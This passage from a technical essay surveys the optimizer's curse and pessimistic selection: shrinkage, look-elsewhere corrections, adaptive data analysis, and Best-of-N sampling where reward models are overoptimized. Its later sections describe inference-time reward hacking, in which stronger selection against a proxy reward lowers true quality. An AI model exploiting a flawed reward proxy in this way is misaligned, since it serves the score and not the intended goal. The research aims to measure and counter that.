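where η(a) is the largest value that t × Φ(a − t) can take for any t, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Here t is the size of the true effect in standard errors, and Φ(a − t) is the greatest chance of making the wrong decision about the group. Very small effects cause little regret because a mistake costs little, and very large ones cause little because mistakes are rare. The rule uses the k that makes the bound smallest.

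The next table applies the formula to ten equally well measured groups, with everything in units of one group's standard error.

| κ | Bound using each group's own estimate (k = 1) | Bound using the average (k = 0) | Best k | Bound at best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.17 |

The improvement over the better of the two simple rules is small here, but a decision maker who used the average when κ was really 1 could do much worse. Ishihara and Kurisu find that their rule can beat both simple rules when the groups differ moderately, and still performs well if κ is somewhat wrong. Their method makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each group, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to picking the single best of many candidates.

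## Whether pessimism should grow with the number of candidates

The top candidate of a thousand usually has a larger error than the top candidate of ten. Whether this calls for more pessimism depends on which quantity "pessimism" refers to and on what the decision maker knows about the true values.

| Quantity | Correct prior | Prior that is too wide | No prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction from the winner's score | Grows with n automatically | Grows with n, but remains too small | Grows with λ |
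| Shrinkage factor k | Stays the same | Should be lower, but by the same amount for every n | Not available |
| Pessimism coefficient λ | Zero | Grows with n, unless k is corrected instead | Grows with n |

Under a correct prior, the deduction grows with the number of candidates only because k applies to a higher score. In the earlier example, the prior was too wide, so the decision maker used k = 0.5 where 0.2 was right. Changing k to 0.2 removes the disappointment for any number of candidates. If the decision maker instead keeps k at 0.5 and subtracts a penalty from the forecast, the penalty has to grow with the number of candidates, from 0.5 standard errors with ten to 1.1 with a thousand and 1.6 with a million.

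### A λ that covers every candidate

Without a prior, a common aim is to make all n lower bounds V_i − λσ_i hold at once. The winner's lower bound then holds too, whichever action wins. For normal errors, the required λ follows in three steps:

- The chance that one particular estimate is more than λ standard errors too high is at most exp(−λ²/2).
- The chance that at least one of the n estimates is that far too high is at most the sum of the separate chances, n × exp(−λ²/2). This step, called the union bound, holds even if the errors are correlated.
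- Setting the sum equal to δ, the risk of failure that the decision maker accepts, gives λ = √(2 ln(n/δ)).

With δ = 0.05, λ is about 3.3 for ten candidates, 4.5 for a thousand and 5.8 for a million. Xiao and colleagues use the same formula for their pessimistic rule.

λ grows slowly because large normal errors are so rare. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 2 ln 2, or about 1.4, to λ². At a thousand candidates, that raises λ from 4.45 to 4.60. The next table compares normal errors with two kinds whose extreme values are more common. It gives the λ, in standard deviations of the error, at which all the lower bounds hold with 95% probability. The normal figures are a little below those from the formula because they use the exact normal distribution instead of the bound in the first step.

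| How the chance of an error above x falls | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Exponentially | 3.3 | 6.5 | 11.4 |
| As 1/x³ | 2.7 | 12.4 | 124 |

With ten candidates, the three kinds of error require similar values of λ, so past choices among few candidates are little help in telling which kind is present. In the last row, λ grows as the cube root of n at the higher values of n, so a thousand times as many candidates require a λ ten times as large. In the earlier example with 1% faulty measurements, λ would have to rise from about 2 for ten candidates to about 18 for a thousand.

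A larger λ also weakens the guarantee that regret is at most 2λσ_b, where σ_b is the standard error of the best action's estimate. But Xiao and colleagues prove that if all actions have about the same number of measurements, the worst-case regret of any rule grows at least in proportion to √(ln n).

Having more actions also strengthens the case for using a pessimistic rule at all. In their comparison where only a random subset of the actions is well measured, the pessimistic rule has a lower regret bound than the optimistic one at least half the time with two actions, and at least 99% of the time with a hundred.

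### A raffle with many noisy prizes

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example where the naive rule's success depends on the number of candidates. A raffle winner may choose either a book worth 10 or one of n widgets worth 1 each. The winner's estimates of these values have errors with a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget.

The highest-scoring widget has an average score of 1 + 4M_n. Subtracting λ standard errors lowers the book's score by λ and each widget's score by 4λ, so on average the book stays ahead if

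10 − λ > 1 + 4M_n − 4λ, or λ > (4M_n − 9)/3

| Widgets | Average score of the top widget | How often raw scores favour a widget | λ at which the average scores tie | λ that picks the book 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 | 13% | none needed | 0.5 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 47% | 0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 68% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 14.0 | over 99% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.5 | over 99% | 3.5 | 4.3 |

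Any fixed λ fails once there are enough widgets. With λ = 2, the top widget ties with the book at about 7,000 widgets, and with λ = 5 at about 600 million. For a million widgets, the formula for covering every candidate gives λ = 5.8. Using that value picks a widget less than once in 10,000 raffles, which is more cautious than necessary because the formula doesn't account for how much better the book is.

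Shrinkage also works here, without adjustment for n. Suppose the decision maker uses one normal prior for all prizes, with mean 1 and variance 9. The shrinkage factor k is then 9/10 for the book and 9/25 for a widget. The book's posterior mean averages 9.1, and the highest posterior mean among a million widgets averages 8.0. Shrinkage subtracts more from a widget the further its score is above the prior mean, whereas a penalty with a fixed λ subtracts the same amount from every widget.

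But this prior is wrong, since it assumes the widgets' values have a standard deviation of 3 when they are all worth the same. With about 60 million widgets, the top-scoring one ranks above the book. By then the widgets' scores are overwhelming evidence against the prior, because they vary no more than they would from errors alone. A decision maker who let the data correct the prior for widgets would not rank any of them above the book.

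### The look-elsewhere effect

Particle physicists routinely adjust for the size of a search. To find a particle of unknown mass, they look for a bump in the data at every mass in some range, and a wide enough range will contain a bump by chance, which they call the look-elsewhere effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) reviews the methods of correcting for it. Most of them estimate a trial factor, which is the chance that noise produces a bump as large as the one observed anywhere in the range, divided by the chance that it does so at one mass chosen in advance.

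The ATLAS experiment's evidence for the Higgs boson was a bump 5.9 standard deviations high. Noise had a 1.7 in a billion chance of producing a bump that high at that particular mass. Accounting for the other masses where one could have appeared multiplied this probability by a trial factor of about 100, to 1.7 in 10 million, or 5.1 standard deviations. The hundredfold correction reduced the significance by only 0.8 standard deviations, for the same reason that λ grows slowly when errors are normal.

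Physicists had a rough version of this correction long before they could calculate trial factors. In 1968 Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance would produce about three bumps of four standard deviations every year, but one of five standard deviations only about every 35 years. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly five standard deviations, and five later became the field's standard for a discovery.

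Roger Dearnaley applies the idea to decisions in the post *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning*. Among 40 options with independent normal errors, about one will be overestimated by two standard deviations or more. If the options are nearly equal in value, that one will probably rank highest. Dearnaley therefore recommends subtracting two standard deviations from every estimate when there are 40 options, and five when there are 200,000. The second figure is too high, because the same reasoning gives about 4.4 standard deviations for 200,000 options and five for about 3.5 million.

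These penalties are close to M_n, so they offset the winner's average error when all options are equally good. They are too small for the 95% guarantee, which the formula puts at about 3.7 standard errors for 40 options.

The argument also affects whether a hazy probability should be treated differently from a well-established one. Dearnaley agrees with Nate Soares that the difference doesn't matter when deciding whether to take a single bet. But when there are many options, those with hazy estimates are more likely to rank highest by mistake. A gamble with exactly known odds needs no penalty, however risky it is, because its expected value contains no estimation error.

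Dearnaley proposes a way to leave out the many options that have no realistic chance of winning. The decision maker puts error bars on every estimate, counts the options whose bars overlap with the leader's, finds the penalty for that smaller number, and repeats. Suppose there are 200,000 options. If their true values vary ten times as much as the errors, the count falls to about 26, then 3, then 1, so the penalty disappears. This is nearly right, since the leader's error averages 0.45 standard deviations. If the true values vary only as much as the errors, almost all the options stay in the count and the penalty remains 4.4 standard deviations, although the leader's error averages 3.2. Shrinkage with the right prior gives the correct average deduction in both cases.

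### Whether the prior already accounts for the search

A Bayesian can reply that a sound prior makes a separate penalty for search unnecessary. Grosso and colleagues show how this works for a particle that could have any of N distinguishable masses, all equally likely beforehand. If a bump is Z standard deviations high, the data favour a particle over pure noise by a factor of roughly

exp(Z²/2)/N

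The numerator measures how well a particle at the best-fitting mass explains the bump. It is divided by N because the prior gave that mass only 1/N of the probability. The factor exceeds 1 when Z is above √(2 ln N), so the evidence the Bayesian requires grows with N in the same way as the λ that covers every candidate. Grosso and colleagues explain that the Bayesian accounts for the search at the start, by spreading the prior over the range, while the classical statistician accounts for it at the end.

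This is consistent with the earlier result that the shrinkage factor doesn't depend on n, which holds when adding candidates doesn't change the prior for each one. In Senn's simulation, every new action is as likely to be good as the others, so doubling the number of actions doubles the expected number of good ones. But if there is at most one particle, doubling the range of masses halves the prior probability of each mass.

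The raffle shows how much this can matter. Suppose every prize is worth either 10 or 1, and the top-scoring prize of a million scores 20.5. That score is roughly 4,500 times as likely for a prize worth 10 as for one worth 1. If each prize has a 1 in 100 chance of being worth 10, regardless of how many prizes there are, the top-scoring prize has about a 98% chance of being worth 10. If exactly one prize in the million is worth 10, that chance is about 0.5%, and its posterior mean is 1.04.

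Decision makers often don't know whether a wider search adds good candidates or only more bad ones. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, study this problem for a researcher trying to identify which variables predict an outcome. Giving each variable a prior probability of one half amounts to expecting half of them to matter, however many the researcher adds. Scott and Berger simulated ten real predictors, some very weak, with increasing numbers of irrelevant variables. With the prior probability fixed at one half, the analysis selected ten irrelevant variables when there were 90, and none when there was only one.

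They then treated the share of real predictors as unknown and used the data to update their estimate of it. This version wrongly selected none of the 90 irrelevant variables. As irrelevant variables accumulate, the estimated share of real predictors falls, so every variable, including the real predictors, needs stronger evidence to be selected. The analysis assigned one moderately strong real predictor a probability of 96% when there was one irrelevant variable, but only 22% when there were 90.

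Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue more broadly for modelling all the candidates together. Their example is a programme for premature and low-birth-weight infants at eight sites. Testing each site separately at the 5% level gives a 34% chance of at least one false alarm if the programme does nothing. The simplest classical correction widens every interval, which reduces the number of sites with a significant effect from seven to five. Gelman and colleagues instead shrink the sites' estimates toward one another. They acknowledge that this approach depends more on the model.

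The same distinction applies to the rule for accepting a candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a system that proposes several changes to itself and adopts the best one only if its measured gain exceeds a threshold. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposed change, s the standard deviation of these effects, and e the standard deviation of the measurement errors. If the errors are independent and the system knows all three figures, the best threshold is

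−μ × e²/s²

The threshold doesn't depend on the number of proposals. Suppose the average proposal does harm, with μ = −2 points, s = 3 and e = 4. The threshold is 3.6 points whether there are four proposals or sixteen, although disappointment rises from 3.3 points to 5.7. A system that raised its threshold as disappointment rose would reject changes that it should expect to help.

The Bayesian reply therefore works if the prior correctly describes how the share of good candidates changes with n, or if the model can learn this. If neither is true, there is still an argument for raising λ with n.

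### Why the raw count can mislead

Even then, the formula needs the effective number of candidates, which is the number of independent candidates that would produce the same error in the top-ranked candidate's score. This rarely equals the number of candidates on the list.

Near-duplicate candidates add little to the winner's expected error. Suppose a thousand equally good candidates have errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.9. As with the plans for one oil field, the shared part of the error doesn't affect which candidate wins. The part specific to each candidate has a standard deviation of √0.1, or 0.32 times the total. The winner's error therefore averages 0.32 × 3.24, or about 1.0 standard deviations, the same as for four independent candidates. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, language models rewrote their own instructions, and roughly half of the error variance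 was shared between rewrites. At that rate, sixteen rewrites count as about six independent ones.

For the same reason, a continuous range contains a finite effective number of options. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) proposed the method physicists now commonly use to estimate the trial factor. In the paper's example, the range of possible masses contained infinitely many values but only about 5.6 effectively independent regions. The trial factor is larger than that because the search can also adjust the mass within a region to fit a bump better. It grows in proportion to the bump's height, and is about 22 for a bump of three standard deviations and 36 for one of five.

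A decision maker who can't calculate the effective number of candidates can estimate it by running the whole search on pure noise many times and recording the winner's average error. If that error is 2.5 standard deviations, the search is equivalent to about a hundred independent candidates. Physicists also used simulated noise to test their own judgement. Gerald Lynch wrote a program that hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones containing no particle. The first experimenter to use it picked two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one.

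Earlier screening can make the effective number of candidates much larger than the number on the final list. Suppose an assistant scores a thousand equally good options and passes on the ten highest, with their scores. The top score will be too high by an average of 3.24 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 if only ten options had been scored. Ten is the right number only if someone measures those options again, with new errors. *The Leaderboard Illusion (2025)* describes such screening on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. The site let a few companies test several models privately and submit only the one they preferred. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

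How many candidates to count is partly a matter of judgement. Grosso and colleagues point out that a student may count the masses in one analysis, while the head of an experiment could count every analysis the collaboration has run, so the same bump may impress the student but not the head. They recommend stating which range the correction covers so that readers can adjust it.

Counting the candidates tried is not enough if somebody designed them using the proxy's scores, because the union bound assumes that the candidates were fixed before the errors were known. The computer scientist Adam Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, gives an example in which all the data are random. An analyst measures how well each of many features predicts a yes-or-no label, then builds one predictor by a majority vote of the features that scored above 50%. With about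 as many features as data points, this predictor scores 67% on the same data, although its true accuracy is 50%.

With a thousand data points, that score is nearly 11 standard errors too high, while the λ for a thousand candidates is only 4.5. The final predictor was one of about 2^1000 that the analyst could have built from different sets of features. Using that number in the formula gives a λ of about 37, which is safe but so large that almost no candidate would pass. The largest error grows with the square root of ln n when candidates are fixed in advance, but it can grow with the square root of n when they are chosen adaptively, because the number of possible final candidates then grows exponentially.

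Limiting the feedback reduces the error. Adam Smith describes methods that answer the analyst's questions less exactly and keep the error roughly proportional to √(r × ln n), where r is the number of rounds in which new questions depend on earlier answers. The majority vote needs only two rounds. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) points out that someone who knows the number of rounds can calculate a limit on the error. The number of rounds can therefore matter more than the number of candidates when a search adapts to the proxy.

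### Raising λ or stopping the search earlier

A decision maker can consider fewer candidates instead of penalizing them more heavily when there are many. Which is better depends on whether the decision maker can tell from the estimates' standard errors which candidates are unreliable.

In the raffle they do, so raising λ works much better than looking at fewer prizes. Someone who looked at all million prizes and used λ = 5.8 would almost always take the book, while someone who looked at only ten would almost certainly never see it. In the example with 1% faulty measurements they don't, so no λ changes the choice, but stopping at a hundred candidates instead of a thousand raises the winner's average true value from about 0.2 to 1.3.

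Stopping earlier can also leave more of the budget for better measurements. Suppose true values have variance 1, a single measurement has an error variance of 4, as in Senn's simulation, and the budget covers 1,000 measurements with independent errors.

| Actions considered | Measurements of each | Winner's average true value | Disappointment if the raw score is the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.45 | 5.80 |
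| 250 | 4 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.12 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 50 | 1.80 | 0.14 |

Considering a hundred actions instead of a thousand raises the winner's true value by almost half and removes most of the disappointment. No choice of λ could achieve this with the thousand single measurements, because their standard errors are all equal. Considering only 20 excludes too many good actions.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* reports a similar trade-off in a real search. It ran GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a language model's instructions and keeps those that score best, on a question-classification task with a fixed budget of 2,250 evaluations. GEPA accumulated 91 candidate programs with 16 test questions and 9 with 256. True accuracy rose by about the same amount in both searches, 18.5 percentage points with 91 candidates and 19.0 with 9. But the scores overstated the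 gain by 26.5 points in the wider search, while they were almost correct in the narrower one.

Stricter acceptance, which resembles a higher λ, did worse in the paper's other experiments. One rule adopted a change only if it passed a significance test at the 5% level. With a small model and 16 questions on the same kind of task, loops using this rule ended 7.4 points below loops that accepted any measured improvement. With a larger model, the gap was 12.3 points. The first rewrite of a crude instruction was usually a real improvement, and the strict rule often rejected it for lack of evidence.

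A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* objects that milder optimization weakens the bias behind the optimizer's curse but doesn't remove it. This is true of stopping early, since even the best of ten scores needs a correction before anyone uses it as a forecast.

But stopping early, like using a quantilizer, limits harm however wrong the proxy is. If one in a million randomly drawn candidates would be disastrous, the chance that a hundred draws include one is at most one in 10,000. No λ gives this protection if the proxy's standard error for a disastrous candidate is tiny. The limit applies only to candidates drawn at random. A search that uses the proxy's scores to design its next candidate can find the disastrous ones much sooner.

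## How much pessimism is needed when a reward model ranks a language model's answers

In best-of-N, a developer samples N answers to one prompt at random from a language model (the base policy), scores them with a reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Best-of-N is a good test of whether pessimism should grow with the number of candidates, because researchers can vary N while keeping the base policy and the reward model the same.

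### How strongly Best-of-N selects

Rank all the answers the base policy might give by their scores, and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. The chance that N random answers all fall below u is u^N, so the winner's percentile has density N × u^(N−1). This density is also the number of times likelier Best-of-N is than the base policy to return an answer at that percentile. Averaging its logarithm over the winners gives the KL divergence from the base policy, in units called nats:

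ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/N for the winner.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the winner comes from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 1% |
| 8 | 1.2 | 8% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 47% |
| 512 | 5.2 | 99% |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | over 99.9% |

Researchers often use this number to measure optimization pressure, but it is only an upper bound, as Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. If the base policy has two possible answers and gives each half the time, selection can at most double the probability of one, so the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.7, even at N = 512.

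The KL divergence grows slowly with N, but selection can multiply an answer's probability by up to N. Best-of-512 therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer that draws from the top 1/512 of answers.

### When true quality rises and then falls

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how selecting the answers that a reward model ranks highest affects true quality. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. It labelled the data on which they trained proxy reward models and scored the answers that each proxy selected. As selection became stronger, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

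Yang and colleagues used a similar set-up, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a proxy of 70 million. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The gold score again started to fall once N was large.

An imperfect reward model doesn't always lead to worse answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount, which leaves the ranking correct.

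*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers, where the scores of each kind follow a normal distribution. Accuracy rises and then falls if right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores are more spread out. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

N = exp(gap² / (2 × spread²))

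where the gap is the difference between the two average scores and the spread is the difference between the two standard deviations. Suppose the gap is 1 and right answers have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 answers. If it is 1.5, the crossover comes at about seven. The formula gives only the rough scale of the turning point, but it shows how much a safe N can depend on small differences between reward models. It also shows that true quality can fall without heavy-tailed errors.

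### Finding the best number of answers

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that true reward has at most one turning point as N increases. To see why, let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at percentile u. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that drawing one more answer changes the average true reward of the winner by

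the sum of u^N × (1 − u) × (change in Q at u)

over all the percentiles at which Q rises or falls. Suppose Q rises up to some percentile p and falls after it. Increasing N by one multiplies each term by its own u, which is less than p for every rise and more than p for every fall. The falls therefore gain weight relative to the rises, so once an extra answer does harm, every further answer does too.

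In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, an answer's true reward Q depends on its proxy percentile u, written as a fraction. Q is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), scaled to peak at 1. The peak is at about the 92nd percentile, and Q drops to zero at the very top. The answer the proxy ranks highest among N has an average true reward of 0.19 at N = 1. That average peaks at 0.68 when N is 12 or 13, then falls to 0.27 at N = 100 and 0.03 at N = 1,000.

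Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose true reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99th, and 0 everywhere else. The winner's average true reward then rises from 0.41 at N = 1 to 0.63 at N = 3, falls to 0.29 at N = 25, and rises again to 0.99 at N = 500. Gui and colleagues prove the correct version, that the curve cannot have more turning points than Q. A developer who stops at the first decline is therefore sure to have found the best N only if Q has a single peak.

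Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the peak, HedgeTune, works as follows:

1. Collect a set of answers with both a proxy score and a true reward for each.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. Calculate how the winner's average true reward changes with N, and find the N at which the change is zero.
4. Round to the nearest whole number.

The developer needs true rewards only once, for this calibration, and can get them from a stronger reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. Khalaf and colleagues had true rewards for 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The best N varied among the small, 44-million-parameter reward models they tested. For some, true reward fell from the start as N increased, so the best choice was a single random answer. In other runs, it fell or stayed flat at first and improved only at large N.

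The developer can also keep N large and choose among the answers at random, favoring those with higher scores. Soft Best-of-N returns each answer with a probability proportional to exp(u/T), where u is the answer's score and the temperature T controls how pessimistic the rule is. At a temperature of zero it always returns the top-scoring answer, and at a very high temperature it picks each answer with nearly equal probability.

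In the same example, the best temperature is zero for up to about 12 answers, because selection isn't yet too strong. With more answers, the best temperature rises, and with it the right amount of pessimism, but it levels off at about 0.07. With very many answers, the rule is almost the same as multiplying the base policy's probabilities by exp(u/T) and rescaling them, so N no longer matters. The average true reward then stays at about 0.66, nearly as high as the 0.68 from the best N.

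### How regret depends on N

HedgeTune needs true rewards, and it finds one N for a whole set of prompts. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, warn that the turning point for a single prompt may be impossible to know. They ask what a developer can guarantee from two quantities:

- The reward model's error, ε, is the square root of its mean squared error on the base policy's answers.
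- The coverage, C, compares the base policy with a policy that gives good answers. It is the number of times likelier the good policy is to give an answer, averaged over that policy's answers. If 10% of the base policy's answers are good and the good policy gives only those, in the same proportions, C is 10. A lower C is better.

Let R be the highest possible reward, with zero the lowest. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret of Best-of-N relative to the good policy is at most

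R × C/N + √N × ε

The part with C/N falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The part with √N grows because the same average error can come from larger and rarer mistakes. If the reward model overrates one answer in N by √N × ε and scores the rest correctly, its mean squared error is (1/N) × N × ε² = ε². A sample of N answers has about a 63% chance of including an overrated one, which may be chosen.

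If ε is 0.01 and R is 1, the reward model could overrate one answer in 100 by 0.1, or one answer in 10,000 by 1, which would give a worthless answer a perfect score. The next table uses these values of ε and R with a coverage of 10.

| N | Loss from missing good answers | Loss from reward-model errors | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
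| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The limit is lowest at about 160 answers. It describes the worst reward model with that average error, and a real one may do much better. But Huang and colleagues prove that for some reward models the regret of Best-of-N grows in proportion to √N. They also prove that no choice of N can guarantee a regret much below ε^(2/3), even when coverage is good. The lowest regret that any method can guarantee is about √C × ε, which is much smaller than ε^(2/3) when ε is small.

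### A penalty that doesn't depend on N

Best-of-N has only one setting, so drawing more answers always means selecting more strongly. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, with a separate penalty β. For each prompt it does the following:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the average of max(0, score − c) over these answers equals β.
3. Draw N more answers and go through them one at a time. Reject any that score below the cutoff, and accept each of the others with probability (score − c)/(R − c).
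4. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one more random answer from the base policy.

Suppose the base policy has five equally likely answers, which score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. With β = 0.2 the cutoff is about 0.47. The top three answers exceed it by 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, and the algorithm returns them with probabilities of 13%, 33% and 53%. With β = 0.05 it returns only the top two, with probabilities of 10% and 90%. If N were large, best-of-N would almost always return the top answer.

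However large N is, the algorithm makes no answer more than roughly R/β times likelier than it was under the base policy. It approximates the policy that maximizes

average score − β × chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. It equals ½ × (average squared ratio − 1), where the average is over the base policy's answers. Penalizing this divergence limits the damage from errors even when we don't know where they are. The average error under the new policy equals the average of ratio × error under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the average squared ratio, times ε, the root-mean-square error under the base policy. For Best-of-N the average squared ratio is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, which explains why its loss from errors can grow as √N × ε.

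For the algorithm, the limit on regret is, again ignoring constants,

√C × ε + β × C + ε²/β

provided that N is at least about R/β, with an extra logarithmic factor. Too large a penalty makes β × C large, and too small a penalty makes ε²/β large. The two are equal at β = ε/√C, which brings the whole limit down to a multiple of √C × ε, the best possible.

N doesn't appear in this formula for β. If the reward model's error doubles, so should the penalty. If good answers become four times rarer, the penalty should halve, because a strong penalty would keep the algorithm from reaching them. In the example with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best β is about 0.003 and the limit on regret is about 0.09, roughly half the lowest limit for Best-of-N. But a developer usually doesn't know C or ε and has to find β by trial and error.

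Huang and colleagues call the algorithm "scaling-monotonic". They guarantee that for a fixed β, the limit on regret holds for every sufficiently large N. They acknowledge in a footnote that, despite the algorithm's name, more answers may make it worse. If its regret is below the limit at some N, that regret may rise as N grows further, though never past the limit.

A KL penalty has no such guarantee at any strength. Sampling from the optimal policy under this penalty can also take about exp(R/β) draws. If R/β is 20, that is nearly 500 million draws, while sampling with a chi-squared penalty takes a modest multiple of 20.

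Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm with N = 8,192, using four reward models to choose among a small language model's answers. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with choosing an answer at random.

| Size of reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
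| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism helped with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two largest. The comparison favours the pessimistic algorithm, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but didn't tune N for Best-of-N. They suspect the differences are small because answers to these tasks are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned Best-of-N is close to optimal for such tasks.

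Adam Block, one of the algorithm's designers, later defended Best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). He and Sriraman note that a well-tuned Best-of-N mostly beat the more complicated algorithm in practice, either in quality or in compute. They judge a method by its win rate, how often its answer is truly better than a random answer from the base policy. By that standard, Best-of-N with the right N is optimal if the reward model usually orders pairs of answers correctly, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse.

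In Sriraman and Block's analysis, best-of-N still fails if N is too large. Their remedy penalizes the new policy only where it makes an answer more than M times as likely as the base policy does, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. But their result gives little reassurance about rare but serious errors, because a win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as equal losses. They also show that a reward model can order pairs well and still lead to high regret in average true reward.

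### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A chi-squared penalty holds back selection in general, so it can also prevent the choice of a good answer that happens to be unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of particular answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. Their method has three steps:

1. Have the base policy answer a set of ordinary questions. Nobody has to check whether the answers are right.
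2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer.
3. For a new prompt, draw N answers and subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from each score. Return the answer with the highest result.

The network predicts well for answers like those it saw in training and badly for others, so its prediction error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. This error takes the place of the standard error in a lower-bound rule, although it is not guaranteed to be proportional to the reward model's actual error.

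Yu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter language model and the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model that did worst in Huang and colleagues' tests. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K questions, but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each entry gives the peak accuracy over all values of N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

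| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy and removed most of the decline. Yu and colleagues write that, with the penalty, accuracy rises steadily as N grows, but their figures show it falling 1.5 percentage points from its peak.

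On BigBench-Hard, selecting answers by the reward model's score did more harm than good. When the highest-scoring of 512 answers was chosen, it was almost never correct. Choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked far better than combining the score with a penalty for unfamiliarity. A pessimistic correction helps only if the score still contains useful information, and here it was best to ignore the score.

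Yu and colleagues also varied the weight on the penalty in tests on GSM8K. A weight of 0 uses only the reward model, and a weight of 1 uses only the penalty. The results differ slightly from those of the main experiment.

| Weight on the penalty | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
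| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

Among these weights, 0.8 gave both the highest peak accuracy and the highest accuracy at N = 512, so the weight did not need to increase with N. But too little pessimism lowered accuracy more at large N. Using 0.2 instead of 0.8 lowered the peak by 2.6 points and the accuracy at N = 512 by 8.5 points.

How well the penalty works depends on what the small network learns to predict and how powerful it is. When it learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representations, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A more powerful small network predicted the representations more accurately, but peak accuracy fell from about 82% to 80%, apparently because the network also predicted those of unfamiliar answers well.

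Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. Only the correct answer ended in the format the prompt asked for. A penalty that detects missing formatting helps in this test, but it might not detect a subtle mistake in a well-formatted answer.

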